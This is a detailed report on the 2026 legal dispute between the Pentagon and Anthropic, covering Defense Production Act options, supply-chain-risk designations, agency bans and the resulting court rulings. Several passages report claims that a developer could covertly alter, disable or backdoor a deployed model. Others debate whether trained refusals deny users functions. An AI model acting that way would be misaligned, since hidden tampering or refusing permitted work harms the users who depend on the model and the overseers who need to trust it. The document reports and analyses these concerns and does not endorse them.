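Hegseth never published the order he had in mind. Axios reported that officials wanted to make Anthropic adapt its model. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, also mentioned the possibility of removing restrictions from the contract. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the difference matters legally. He asked whether the act can make a company supply something it doesn't already make, and whether each demand was for an existing product or a new one.

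#### Deliver the existing model first

The government would almost certainly win if it only wanted access to Claude ahead of other customers. The act explicitly authorises this, and agencies regularly use this power in defence procurement, including for software and IT services. Anthropic could object to details of an order, such as a demand for more capacity than the Pentagon needed or for delivery earlier than it could use, since the rules forbid both.

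But a priority order on Anthropic's regular terms would not have settled the dispute, because the Pentagon already had Claude and the order would have left both restrictions in the contract.

#### Deliver it without the contractual limits

Rozenshtein thought this was the demand the Pentagon most likely had in mind. The government could argue that Claude without the two bans is the same product, with the same weights and abilities, sold on different terms. It could cite the president's power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. It could also argue that "terms of sale or payment" means matters such as price and credit, and that a seller can't use those terms to control what a buyer does with the goods.

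Congress doesn't let the government use Title I to make a private company help with chemical or biological warfare unless the president, or a cabinet-level official he designates, authorises it. Congress set no similar limit for autonomous weapons. This helps the government, because it suggests that a company can't refuse an order on the grounds that it objects to weapons other than chemical or biological ones.

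Anthropic could answer that its usage policy is part of the service it sells, and that no customer can buy Claude without one. It already gave the Pentagon looser terms than the public, so it was not discriminating against defence orders. Anthropic could also argue from the wording of the act, which lets the president compel a company to accept a contract "for the purpose of assuring such priority". That language is about whose order the company fills first and contains nothing about rewriting the terms.

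The allocation power is broader as written, but Commerce has restricted it in *Allocation Actions*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations. Officials may use it only when priority orders can't secure enough supply, or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the civilian economy. They must first write a plan, and must spread the burden fairly among suppliers. The rules also use a seller's existing terms as the baseline for judging whether the seller is treating an allocation order unfairly.

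These conditions fit a shortage of a material such as copper much better than a dispute over a usage policy. The government could argue that there was a shortage, because no other company had a model on the classified networks. It would still have trouble explaining how an order aimed at one company spread the burden fairly. The Commerce Department could change the rules, but that would ordinarily require a new rulemaking.

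Experts disagreed about who would win. Bullock thought neither side's case was "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator research centre, expected the government to lose. He told the Associated Press that nobody had ever used the act to dictate a company's terms of service. I think the government's argument is stronger under the statute than under Commerce's rules, so the outcome would depend largely on whether a court held Commerce to those rules as written.

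#### Retrain the model

An order to remove Claude's trained refusals would be the hardest for the government to defend. Its best support in the act is the definition of "services", which includes effort needed for the "development" of a critical technology item (U.S. Code, 2021). Retraining a model is arguably development. The president can also compel anyone "capable" of performing a contract, and Anthropic is clearly capable of training models.

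The objection is that a retrained Claude would be a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, has noted that some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), think they can make companies accept orders for things they don't ordinarily make. He argued that Congress would have had to state such a power clearly and hadn't. In its public guidance, which is narrower than the position Baker described, FEMA tells contractors to accept a rated order if they normally sell the material or service and can meet the delivery terms.

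Courts also tend to doubt that Congress has granted a sweeping power through vague wording, a principle known as the major questions doctrine. According to Rozenshtein, the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government could reply that the act, unlike many statutes in major questions cases, exists to let presidents direct the economy.

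The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The government is in a stronger position here because the Defense Production Act explicitly grants a power to compel, while the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which only fills gaps in other laws. A court could still hesitate to make a company build something it considers dangerous.

Title I of the Defense Production Act doesn't cover employment contracts, so the government could order Anthropic to retrain Claude but could not order any particular engineer to stay and do the work.

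### Constitutional objections

**Compelled speech.** Anthropic would have a weak First Amendment claim against an order for faster delivery. It would have a stronger claim against an order to drop the contractual limits, but that order would still resemble the requirement in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could require law schools to admit military recruiters. The schools remained free to criticise the military, and few people would think they endorsed its policies by letting recruiters in. Anthropic could likewise supply Claude and continue to object.

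Forced retraining raises a harder question, because if a developer's training choices are editorial, the government would be making Anthropic produce a model that expresses values the company rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how broadly that protection applies. The government could also argue that Claude Gov answers analysts on closed networks, where nobody would mistake its output for a public statement by Anthropic.

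Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. A rated order comes with payment, so Anthropic could dispute little except the amount if the order were for faster delivery. Against the other two demands, Anthropic could claim that it had lost the right to decide how others use its technology, or that it had to hand over work it would never have sold.

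Even a successful takings claim might not have helped Anthropic keep its restrictions. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property, but held that a company generally can't block a taking if it can sue for compensation afterwards. Anthropic would probably have received compensation while the Pentagon kept using Claude without the restrictions.

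**Limits on presidential power.** In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, because Congress had not authorised the seizure. At the time the Defense Production Act contained its own procedure for taking property, which the government had considered too slow.

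Under *Youngstown*, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised what he does. A simple priority order would have that authorisation. If the act doesn't authorise the other two demands, the president could not easily justify them by citing his general responsibility for defence. The constitutional objection would therefore probably succeed or fail with the statutory one. Unlike a claim for compensation, it could stop the order.

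### Reactions and outcome

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, senior Democrats on the committee that oversees the act, accused Trump and Hegseth of trying to "extort American companies" (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA to Force*). They warned that using the act this way would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. They had some leverage, since the act was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

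Several critics on the free-market right also objected. In *Pentagon to Anthropic*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Brown (2026) called the dispute a "frightening picture" of how far the government would go to get AI without safeguards. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considered the threats executive overreach that other technology companies would notice. In *The Defense Production Act*, her colleague Grabow (2026) later argued that presidents of both parties had turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

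Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, expected the two sides to reach an agreement. He told reporters that if they didn't, "there are other sources". The Pentagon had already signed a contract with xAI to put Grok on classified systems and had sped up talks with OpenAI and Google.

The Pentagon did not carry out this threat. After Amodei's refusal, Trump said of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it. We don't want it" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How to Think About the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute*). That statement would have conflicted with an order declaring the same technology necessary for national defence. The government instead carried out its other threat, to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic received a letter confirming the designation on 4 March, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

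Trump used the act later in 2026, during the war with Iran, to address constraints on munitions production, CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing as Iran war*. As of early December, there was no public record of a Title I order against Anthropic or any other AI developer, so no court had decided whether the act can override a use restriction.

Rozenshtein had pointed out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to make Anthropic give in. Anthropic didn't give in, but a company with less money for lawyers, or one more dependent on defence contracts, might have.

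## The designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, February to October 2026

At 3:47 pm on Friday 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline had passed, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. At 5:14 pm, Hegseth announced on X that military contractors were barred from doing business with the company. On Wednesday 4 March, Anthropic received two Pentagon letters dated 3 March, each designating it a supply-chain risk under a different statute.

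These four acts applied to different people and rested on different authority, though news reports often treat them as a single blacklisting. For example, Trump's post affected a software firm that worked only for the Treasury, but the other three acts did not.

### The two posts

Trump directed "EVERY Federal Agency" to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" and said the government would never do business with the company again. Agencies already using its products, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was not helpful during that period.

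He cited no statute. His order covered the government's use of Claude, not private firms' use of it for their own business. But it had no end date, and it applied to agencies outside defence.

In his post, which Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026) reproduces, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which still required formal paperwork. He also ordered that, "effective immediately", no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

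Read literally, the ban on commercial activity would have stopped a shipyard from using Claude to write its staff newsletter. It would also have threatened Anthropic's access to funding and computing power. Amazon and Google both do business with the military, and each owns at least 10% of Anthropic's stock, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026).

Just Security's *What Hegseth’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation of Anthropic Does and Doesn’t Mean* pointed out that Hegseth wrote as if the decision were final, but there was no sign that the Pentagon had carried it out. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban on commercial activity, but they refused at a March hearing to agree to a court order blocking it.

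Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon could enforce the ban anyway, by quietly denying new contracts to firms that ignored it. A contractor whose largest customer was the Pentagon therefore had good reason to drop Claude even if its lawyers thought the ban was invalid.

### The two letters

Congress enacted section 3252 in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks, according to the legal site Lawfare. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713, enacted in 2018, is broader.

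| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the risk | Someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system in order to spy on it, disrupt it or degrade it | Someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it, for similar ends |
| Must that person be an "adversary"? | Yes | No, the statute covers "any person" |
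| Systems covered | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons, and technology bought for them | Information technology generally, including cloud services, telecommunications and products that contain it |
| Findings required | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, plus a statement of which purchases the exclusion covers |
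| Notice to the company beforehand | Not required by the statute | Required, with 30 days to respond, but an agency can postpone this if national security is urgently at stake |
| Notice to Congress | Required, with a discussion of the less intrusive measures considered | Required |
| Court of review | None specified; Anthropic sued in a federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |

The most important difference between sections 3252 and 4713 is the word "adversary". To use section 3252, the Pentagon had to treat an American company with a top secret facility clearance as a potential adversary of the United States. Section 4713 required it to show only that someone might sabotage or manipulate the product. The same facts could therefore satisfy one statute and not the other, and two courts later reached opposite results.

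In the section 3252 letter, Hegseth excluded Anthropic from national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor. The exclusion took effect at once and had no end date, though Anthropic had 30 days to appeal to the Pentagon.

The section 4713 letter covered more technology because it applied to "all" Anthropic products and services within the statute. These could include software on the Pentagon's ordinary office networks. The exclusion would last until Hegseth changed or ended it in writing.

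Neither letter applied to civilian agencies. To exclude Anthropic under section 4713, the Treasury would have had to make its own determination. The 2018 act also allows exclusion orders that cover several agencies, but Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reported in April that the government had not issued one against Anthropic.

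The Pentagon gave Anthropic no chance to respond before designating it under section 4713. Anthropic argued that the case did not qualify for the statute's emergency exception. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the law gives a company 60 days from the notice to go to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic did so on 9 March, ten days before it received the determination on which the notice was based.

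### How a designation reaches subcontractors

Much of the Pentagon's use of Claude came through other companies. Palantir, for example, ran Claude inside the Maven Smart System, a platform the military uses to sort and analyse data. If the Pentagon had only ended its own agreement with Anthropic, Claude could have stayed inside Palantir's product.

The government told the court that its normal purchasing powers would not deal with the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor. This is its best explanation for why it did not simply stop buying from Anthropic. Judge Lin was unconvinced, partly because the Pentagon had not given this reason when it made the designation.

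She also pointed to the rules on debarment, the usual way to ban a company from government contracts. Contractors generally cannot give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000. The rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, so it might not have covered the standard version of Claude.

A supply-chain-risk designation can reach a subcontractor more directly:

1. The secretary determines in writing that a supplier poses a risk.
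2. The Pentagon refuses to let its contractors hire that supplier as a subcontractor, or orders them to exclude it.
3. Each contractor stops using the supplier on the affected work and makes sure that its own subcontractors do too.

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to write the restriction on Anthropic "into all current and future contracts" with the defence industry. The rules under section 3252 are narrower than that instruction suggests. They cover equipment that a Pentagon contract requires the contractor to use, or to use to a significant extent in doing the work, but exempt equipment the contractor acquires incidentally, such as an ordinary office computer.

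Suppose a firm sells mission-planning software to the Pentagon for a national security system and uses Claude for four tasks. The table shows how Hegseth's post and the two letters would affect each task.

| What the firm uses Claude for | Hegseth's post, read literally | Section 3252 letter | Section 4713 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a feature inside the planning software, with Anthropic as a formal subcontractor | Banned | Banned | Banned |
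| Helping engineers write the software's code, under a general licence | Banned | Allowed | Unclear, because the statute covers more kinds of technology |
| Analysing crop data for the Department of Agriculture | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Checking invoices and writing job adverts | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |

The answers for section 3252 follow what the Justice Department told the California court in March. According to Wiley Connect, its lawyers said the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project. The Pentagon could still tell a contractor not to write code with Claude, but only under some other power. Trump's order could also bar the crop analysis if the Department of Agriculture counted it as using Anthropic's technology.

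A firm that obeyed Hegseth's post would therefore have dropped Claude for all four tasks, while the government's lawyers thought section 3252 required it to drop only one. The lawyers explained this only after Anthropic sued, and by then contractors had started looking for replacements.

### The Michael memorandum

Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave the reasons for the designation in a four-page memorandum dated Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment for section 3252 to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation in 2025.

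He wrote that the risk had grown during the talks from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an "unacceptable national security threat". He gave four main reasons.

The first was Anthropic's refusal to accept the "all lawful uses" term. Michael argued that the company was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on its own limits, and that this met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. But a contract clause is unlike typical sabotage, because the customer can read it before signing.

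Michael also feared Anthropic's power over the model. He called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and said Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation if it thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. He said the Pentagon would then be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or back doors.

The government soon abandoned part of this argument. In a court declaration on 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had it. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from new versions of Claude.

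That narrower concern is harder to dismiss because nobody can yet inspect a large language model and rule out every hidden behaviour. Tests cover only the situations that testers think of, and a developer that wanted to hide a flaw would know more about the model than its customer. However, the Pentagon tested each version before using it, and the government did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found any tampering.

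The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic in particular. Michael's other two reasons were about trust. He repeated his complaint that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and said the existing contract clearly permitted that use. He also accused the company of exploiting the talks for "public relations" and acting in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

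A customer may reasonably worry about a supplier that argues with it in public during confidential talks. But Hegseth had also publicly criticised Anthropic's position, and a company can criticise its customer without intending to sabotage it. By citing Anthropic's public criticism as a reason for the designation, the government also gave the company its strongest evidence that it was being punished for speech.

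The Pentagon had little other evidence on file. It had commissioned an outside firm's background report on Anthropic, dated 26 February, but Judge Lin found that the report did not support Michael's account of the risks.

Michael was still negotiating when the designation took effect. On the morning of 4 March he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government later argued that it would not have kept talking if its aim had been to punish Anthropic for its public statements. Yet the email is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, since a signed contract would not stop a company that secretly intended to tamper with its model. The email fits better with officials using the designation to pressure Anthropic, or with different officials pursuing different plans.

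The same day, The Information, a technology news site, published a memo that Amodei had sent to his staff on 27 February. In it, he called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. The government later cited the memo as another reason for distrust, but Hegseth had made his determination the day before the memo was published, so it cannot have influenced him.

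### Agencies cut access

Civilian agencies began to act within hours of Trump's post. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, an AI service for federal agencies. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency said it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

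More agencies followed over the next few days. On 28 February the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise a Claude model, and on 2 March the Treasury announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told staff to block Anthropic's tools with a firewall.

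Judge Lin identified 13 civilian agencies that took steps against Anthropic. She found that eight had issued final orders to stop using its products:

- Treasury
- State
- Energy
- Homeland Security
- the General Services Administration
- the Office of Personnel Management
- the Federal Housing Finance Agency
- the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

There was not enough evidence of a final decision at the other five, which were Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, NASA and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

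Most of these agencies acted before Anthropic had received either letter, and the letters did not apply to them. In the civilian government, a social media post that cited no law therefore did more damage than the two formal designations. After Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, the General Services Administration reversed some of this damage, announcing on 3 April that it was restoring Anthropic's products to its own services and to its purchasing schedule.

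The Pentagon moved more slowly because it depended more on Claude. Its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Counting from 5 March, the deadline was 1 September. Judge Lin's order did not affect the section 4713 designation, so the removal could continue.

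Accounts differ on whether the government cancelled Anthropic's contracts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case states that the Pentagon cancelled them, but the government told Judge Lin that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts.

Not all of the department avoided Anthropic. In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began deploying Mythos. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. Judge Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence explaining why it would seek such work with a company it considered an intolerable security risk.

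### Customers and revenue

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, expressing what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". Several law firms warned clients that defence contractors might be wise to reconsider their dealings with the company. Trade associations told the court that their members faced terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude.

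The concern spread beyond defence. One partner that paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which neither Pentagon letter covered. The partner may have been following Trump's order, or it may have wanted to avoid association with a company he had attacked.

Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100%. It put its total loss of 2026 revenue at "multiple billions of dollars". In its emergency motion to the D.C. Circuit, the company said contracts worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars were at risk.

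The government answered that press reports from April and June showed Anthropic's revenue growing. Judge Lin gave this little weight, because by then she had blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation. Those measures were in force for only about five weeks, so no one can check the forecast against what happened. Anthropic also had an incentive to give a high figure, since it was asking the courts for relief.

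The customers' reaction is better evidence of how the designation put pressure on Anthropic. Many had no practical way to find out quickly which uses of Claude remained safe, and for some, replacing it was cheaper than risking a government contract. The government could therefore hurt Anthropic's private business without enforcing the ban on commercial activity.

### The Pentagon stops using Claude

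By September the administration was sending conflicting signals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had restored access to Anthropic's newest models in June, told Axios, "We trust Anthropic," and said the company was "back on the right side". The next day, 3 September, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" at the Pentagon and for the defence industry (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

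On 10 September, a week after Judge Lin struck down the section 3252 designation, the one under section 4713 was still in force. Michael told a defence conference that day that it was the more important of the two because the case against it was before a higher court.

He also told reporters there that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said all the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago". The 180-day deadline had already passed, and he expected to finish the move by the end of September.

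Michael said it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to rely on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, because troops would have had inferior tools if that model had fallen behind its rivals. This is a sound argument for having several suppliers, but it does not explain why Anthropic could not be one of them.

Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, later said that replacing Claude had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men had reasons to describe the change as a success. Michael had led the case against Anthropic, and Palantir sells the platform that had to switch models.

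Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. But the official blamed the difference on features missing from the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model is better.

BBC News reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. According to a summary on the South Korean news site iNews24, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), the Pentagon had planned to remove them all by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was built into so many of its systems.

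## The court cases over the designation, March to December 2026

On 9 March 2026 Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. It won in San Francisco and lost in Washington, and both results could still change on appeal.

### Why there were two cases

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under section 4713. It challenged the section 3252 designation in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, before Judge Lin.

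In California, Anthropic also challenged Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. Judge Lin therefore considered the government's whole response to Anthropic, including the insults in both posts. The three appeals judges in Washington had to decide only whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain under section 4713.

### The first rulings, March and April

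Judge Lin, whom President Biden had appointed, ruled first. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. The injunction returned everyone to their position before Trump's post. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to another supplier.

The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 2 April. It did not ask the court to suspend the injunction during the appeal, although it was arguing that Anthropic posed an unacceptable risk to national security.

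Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay, which would have suspended the section 4713 designation until the court decided the case. All three judges refused on 8 April. The court said the case raised "novel and difficult questions" on which it had found little precedent. It did not try to answer them yet and instead compared the harm to each side.

The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover. But they noted that Amodei had said the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, and that the dispute seemed to have been good publicity. Amodei had told staff that Claude was now second in the App Store. The judges also thought a stay would force the military to keep an unwanted supplier during a war, which they called "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon gets vital AI technology.

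A stay could have left the Pentagon free to drop Claude by ordinary means, as Judge Lin's injunction had, so the judges overstated its effect. Their concern applies better to contractors, because the Pentagon said its ordinary purchasing powers didn't cover Anthropic as a subcontractor.

Fox News reported that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness", but the government won only on timing. The court sped up the case and agreed that Anthropic had raised substantial challenges. It also told both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them.

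At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth, Bloomberg reported. On 3 June, Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation. Anthropic filed a second petition, and the court combined it with the first.

### The final rulings, August and September

In California both sides asked for summary judgment, a final decision without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. At the hearing on 30 July, Judge Lin called the government's position "really troubling" and said its case had got worse over time, according to Fortune (2026). She asked whether ending a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

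Judge Lin ruled on 27 August. Anthropic won on speech, due process and section 3252, and on most of its claims against individual agencies. It lost its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not shown that a president clearly lacks the power to tell agencies to stop using a product. The government asked Judge Lin to delay the permanent injunction by seven days, but she refused because it had obeyed her temporary injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

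The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Katsas wrote the opinion and Rao joined it. Judge Karen Henderson, an appointee of President George H. W. Bush, dissented. Reuters called the ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026).

### Was Anthropic punished for speaking?

Judge Lin used the Ninth Circuit's test for retaliation, which requires a company to prove three things:

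1. It did something that the First Amendment protects.
2. The government's response would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing.
3. The protected activity was a substantial motive for that response.

If the company proves all three, the government can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway. Showing that it could have done so is not enough.

The government did not contest the second point. It contested the first by arguing that a negotiation over contract terms involves no protected speech. Judge Lin rejected this argument, citing *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that a union's bargaining with a public employer can be speech on matters of great public concern. Amodei's essay, interview and statement were about how far a government should go in using AI, which concerns many people besides the parties to one contract.

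Judge Lin's evidence of motive came mostly from the officials themselves. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memorandum cited the company's public statements as a reason to distrust it. Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties on social media one day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, before the Pentagon had begun the formal process. The judge thought this made little sense unless they wanted to make an example of the company.

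The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused in private. It pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials acted only when the company refused the "all lawful uses" term. Judge Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon granted Anthropic a security clearance and praised its work. She found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until after the dispute became public.

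Judge Lin also relied on a filing from the summer, in which the Pentagon's lawyers wrote that they feared secret changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing.

This is the weakest step in her reasoning. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that he would designate it if it did not accept the term by Friday, which implies that accepting would have been enough to avoid designation. He made the threat two days before Amodei's public refusal, so the refusal can't have caused it. The threat could still have been a response to the earlier essay and interview.

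The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that it had not caused the exclusion. The majority said the Pentagon acted because of the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential", which it contrasted with Anthropic's support for more regulation of AI.

The two courts therefore considered slightly different questions. Judge Lin focused on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand. An official might want to punish Anthropic for embarrassing him in the press even if he doesn't care what it thinks about AI regulation.

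Courts use the *Pickering* balancing test when the government acts as a customer. Judge Lin held that it didn't apply here, because no ordinary customer can ban a company from every federal agency and tell other firms to stop dealing with it. The government's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the test covers only decisions to keep or end contracts.

She then applied the test anyway and still ruled for Anthropic. She reasoned that a secret flaw in a military model would not justify barring agencies with no national security role from using Claude. She also saw no sign that officials really feared sabotage, since they had considered compelling Anthropic to supply the military and were still discussing work on Mythos.

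The section 4713 exclusion covers only what the Pentagon buys and what its contractors use on its work, so it is much closer to a customer's decision than Hegseth's ban is. That makes the appeals court's conclusion on speech easier to defend for the exclusion than it would be for the ban.

### "Adversary" and "manipulate"

The definition in section 3252 requires an "adversary", and Michael had written that Anthropic met it by insisting on its own contract terms. Judge Lin held that the statute is about covert acts and hacks, which differ greatly from a company openly stating its terms. She reasoned that if asking awkward questions made a supplier an adversary, the statute would no longer limit the secretary at all. A Lawfare article made a similar point, calling the statute's key terms "espionage verbs".

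The government asked the judge to defer to its expertise in predicting risk. She was willing to defer a great deal, but found that the Pentagon had not identified any specific reason to think Anthropic would commit sabotage. It had not explained why the company's stubbornness meant that it might poison its models.

Section 4713 has no "adversary" requirement, and the D.C. Circuit majority relied on its broadest words, which cover anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority's argument had three steps:

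1. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which changes the product's design.
2. A refusal denies the user a function of the product.
3. Anthropic therefore manipulates Claude in the sense Congress meant, whatever its reasons.

In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, the majority wrote that it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But it held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

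Congress listed "manipulate" after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so Henderson read it as meaning only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, the statute does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

Congress put "maliciously" before one verb in the statute but not before "manipulate", and it replaced the older statute's "adversary" with "any person". Both choices favour the majority. But a general phrase at the end of a list, like "otherwise manipulate", usually takes its meaning from the examples before it, which favours Henderson.

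Her reading also avoids classing every major developer as a manipulator of its own product. They all train their models to refuse some requests, which counts as manipulation under the majority's reading. If a rival's model declines to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, its developer has changed the design and denied the user a function, just as Anthropic did when Claude refused requests from the CDC. The majority's definition would therefore do little to separate risky suppliers from safe ones.

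The rival could still argue that less intrusive measures were available, but the majority applied that condition leniently. It accepted Hegseth's preference for "making a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude, even though Anthropic's lawyers could argue that the Pentagon should have looked at which uses were dangerous.

Judge Lin was much stricter about the same condition in section 3252. Hegseth had declared in writing that no less intrusive measure was available, but she found no evidence that anyone had considered one. He also sent six identical letters to congressional committees, which left out the discussion of alternatives that the statute required.

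### Can Anthropic change a model the Pentagon is using?

Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic responded with sworn declarations from Kaplan and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. They said the company can't reach a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems.

Ramasamy also described how the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of the model before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests.

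The government told Judge Lin that access to deployed models was "not DoW's true concern". It cited Ramasamy's description of the testing in its own defence, but complained that Anthropic should have sent this information to the Pentagon instead of filing it in court. Judge Lin replied that Anthropic could not have known what to rebut, because it learned the reasons for the designation only after it sued.

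The remaining concern was about future versions of Claude. The government's lawyers argued at the July hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't properly evaluate them, Fortune reported. Judge Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and could refuse one it didn't trust, and because the government had offered no evidence that its existing tests were inadequate.

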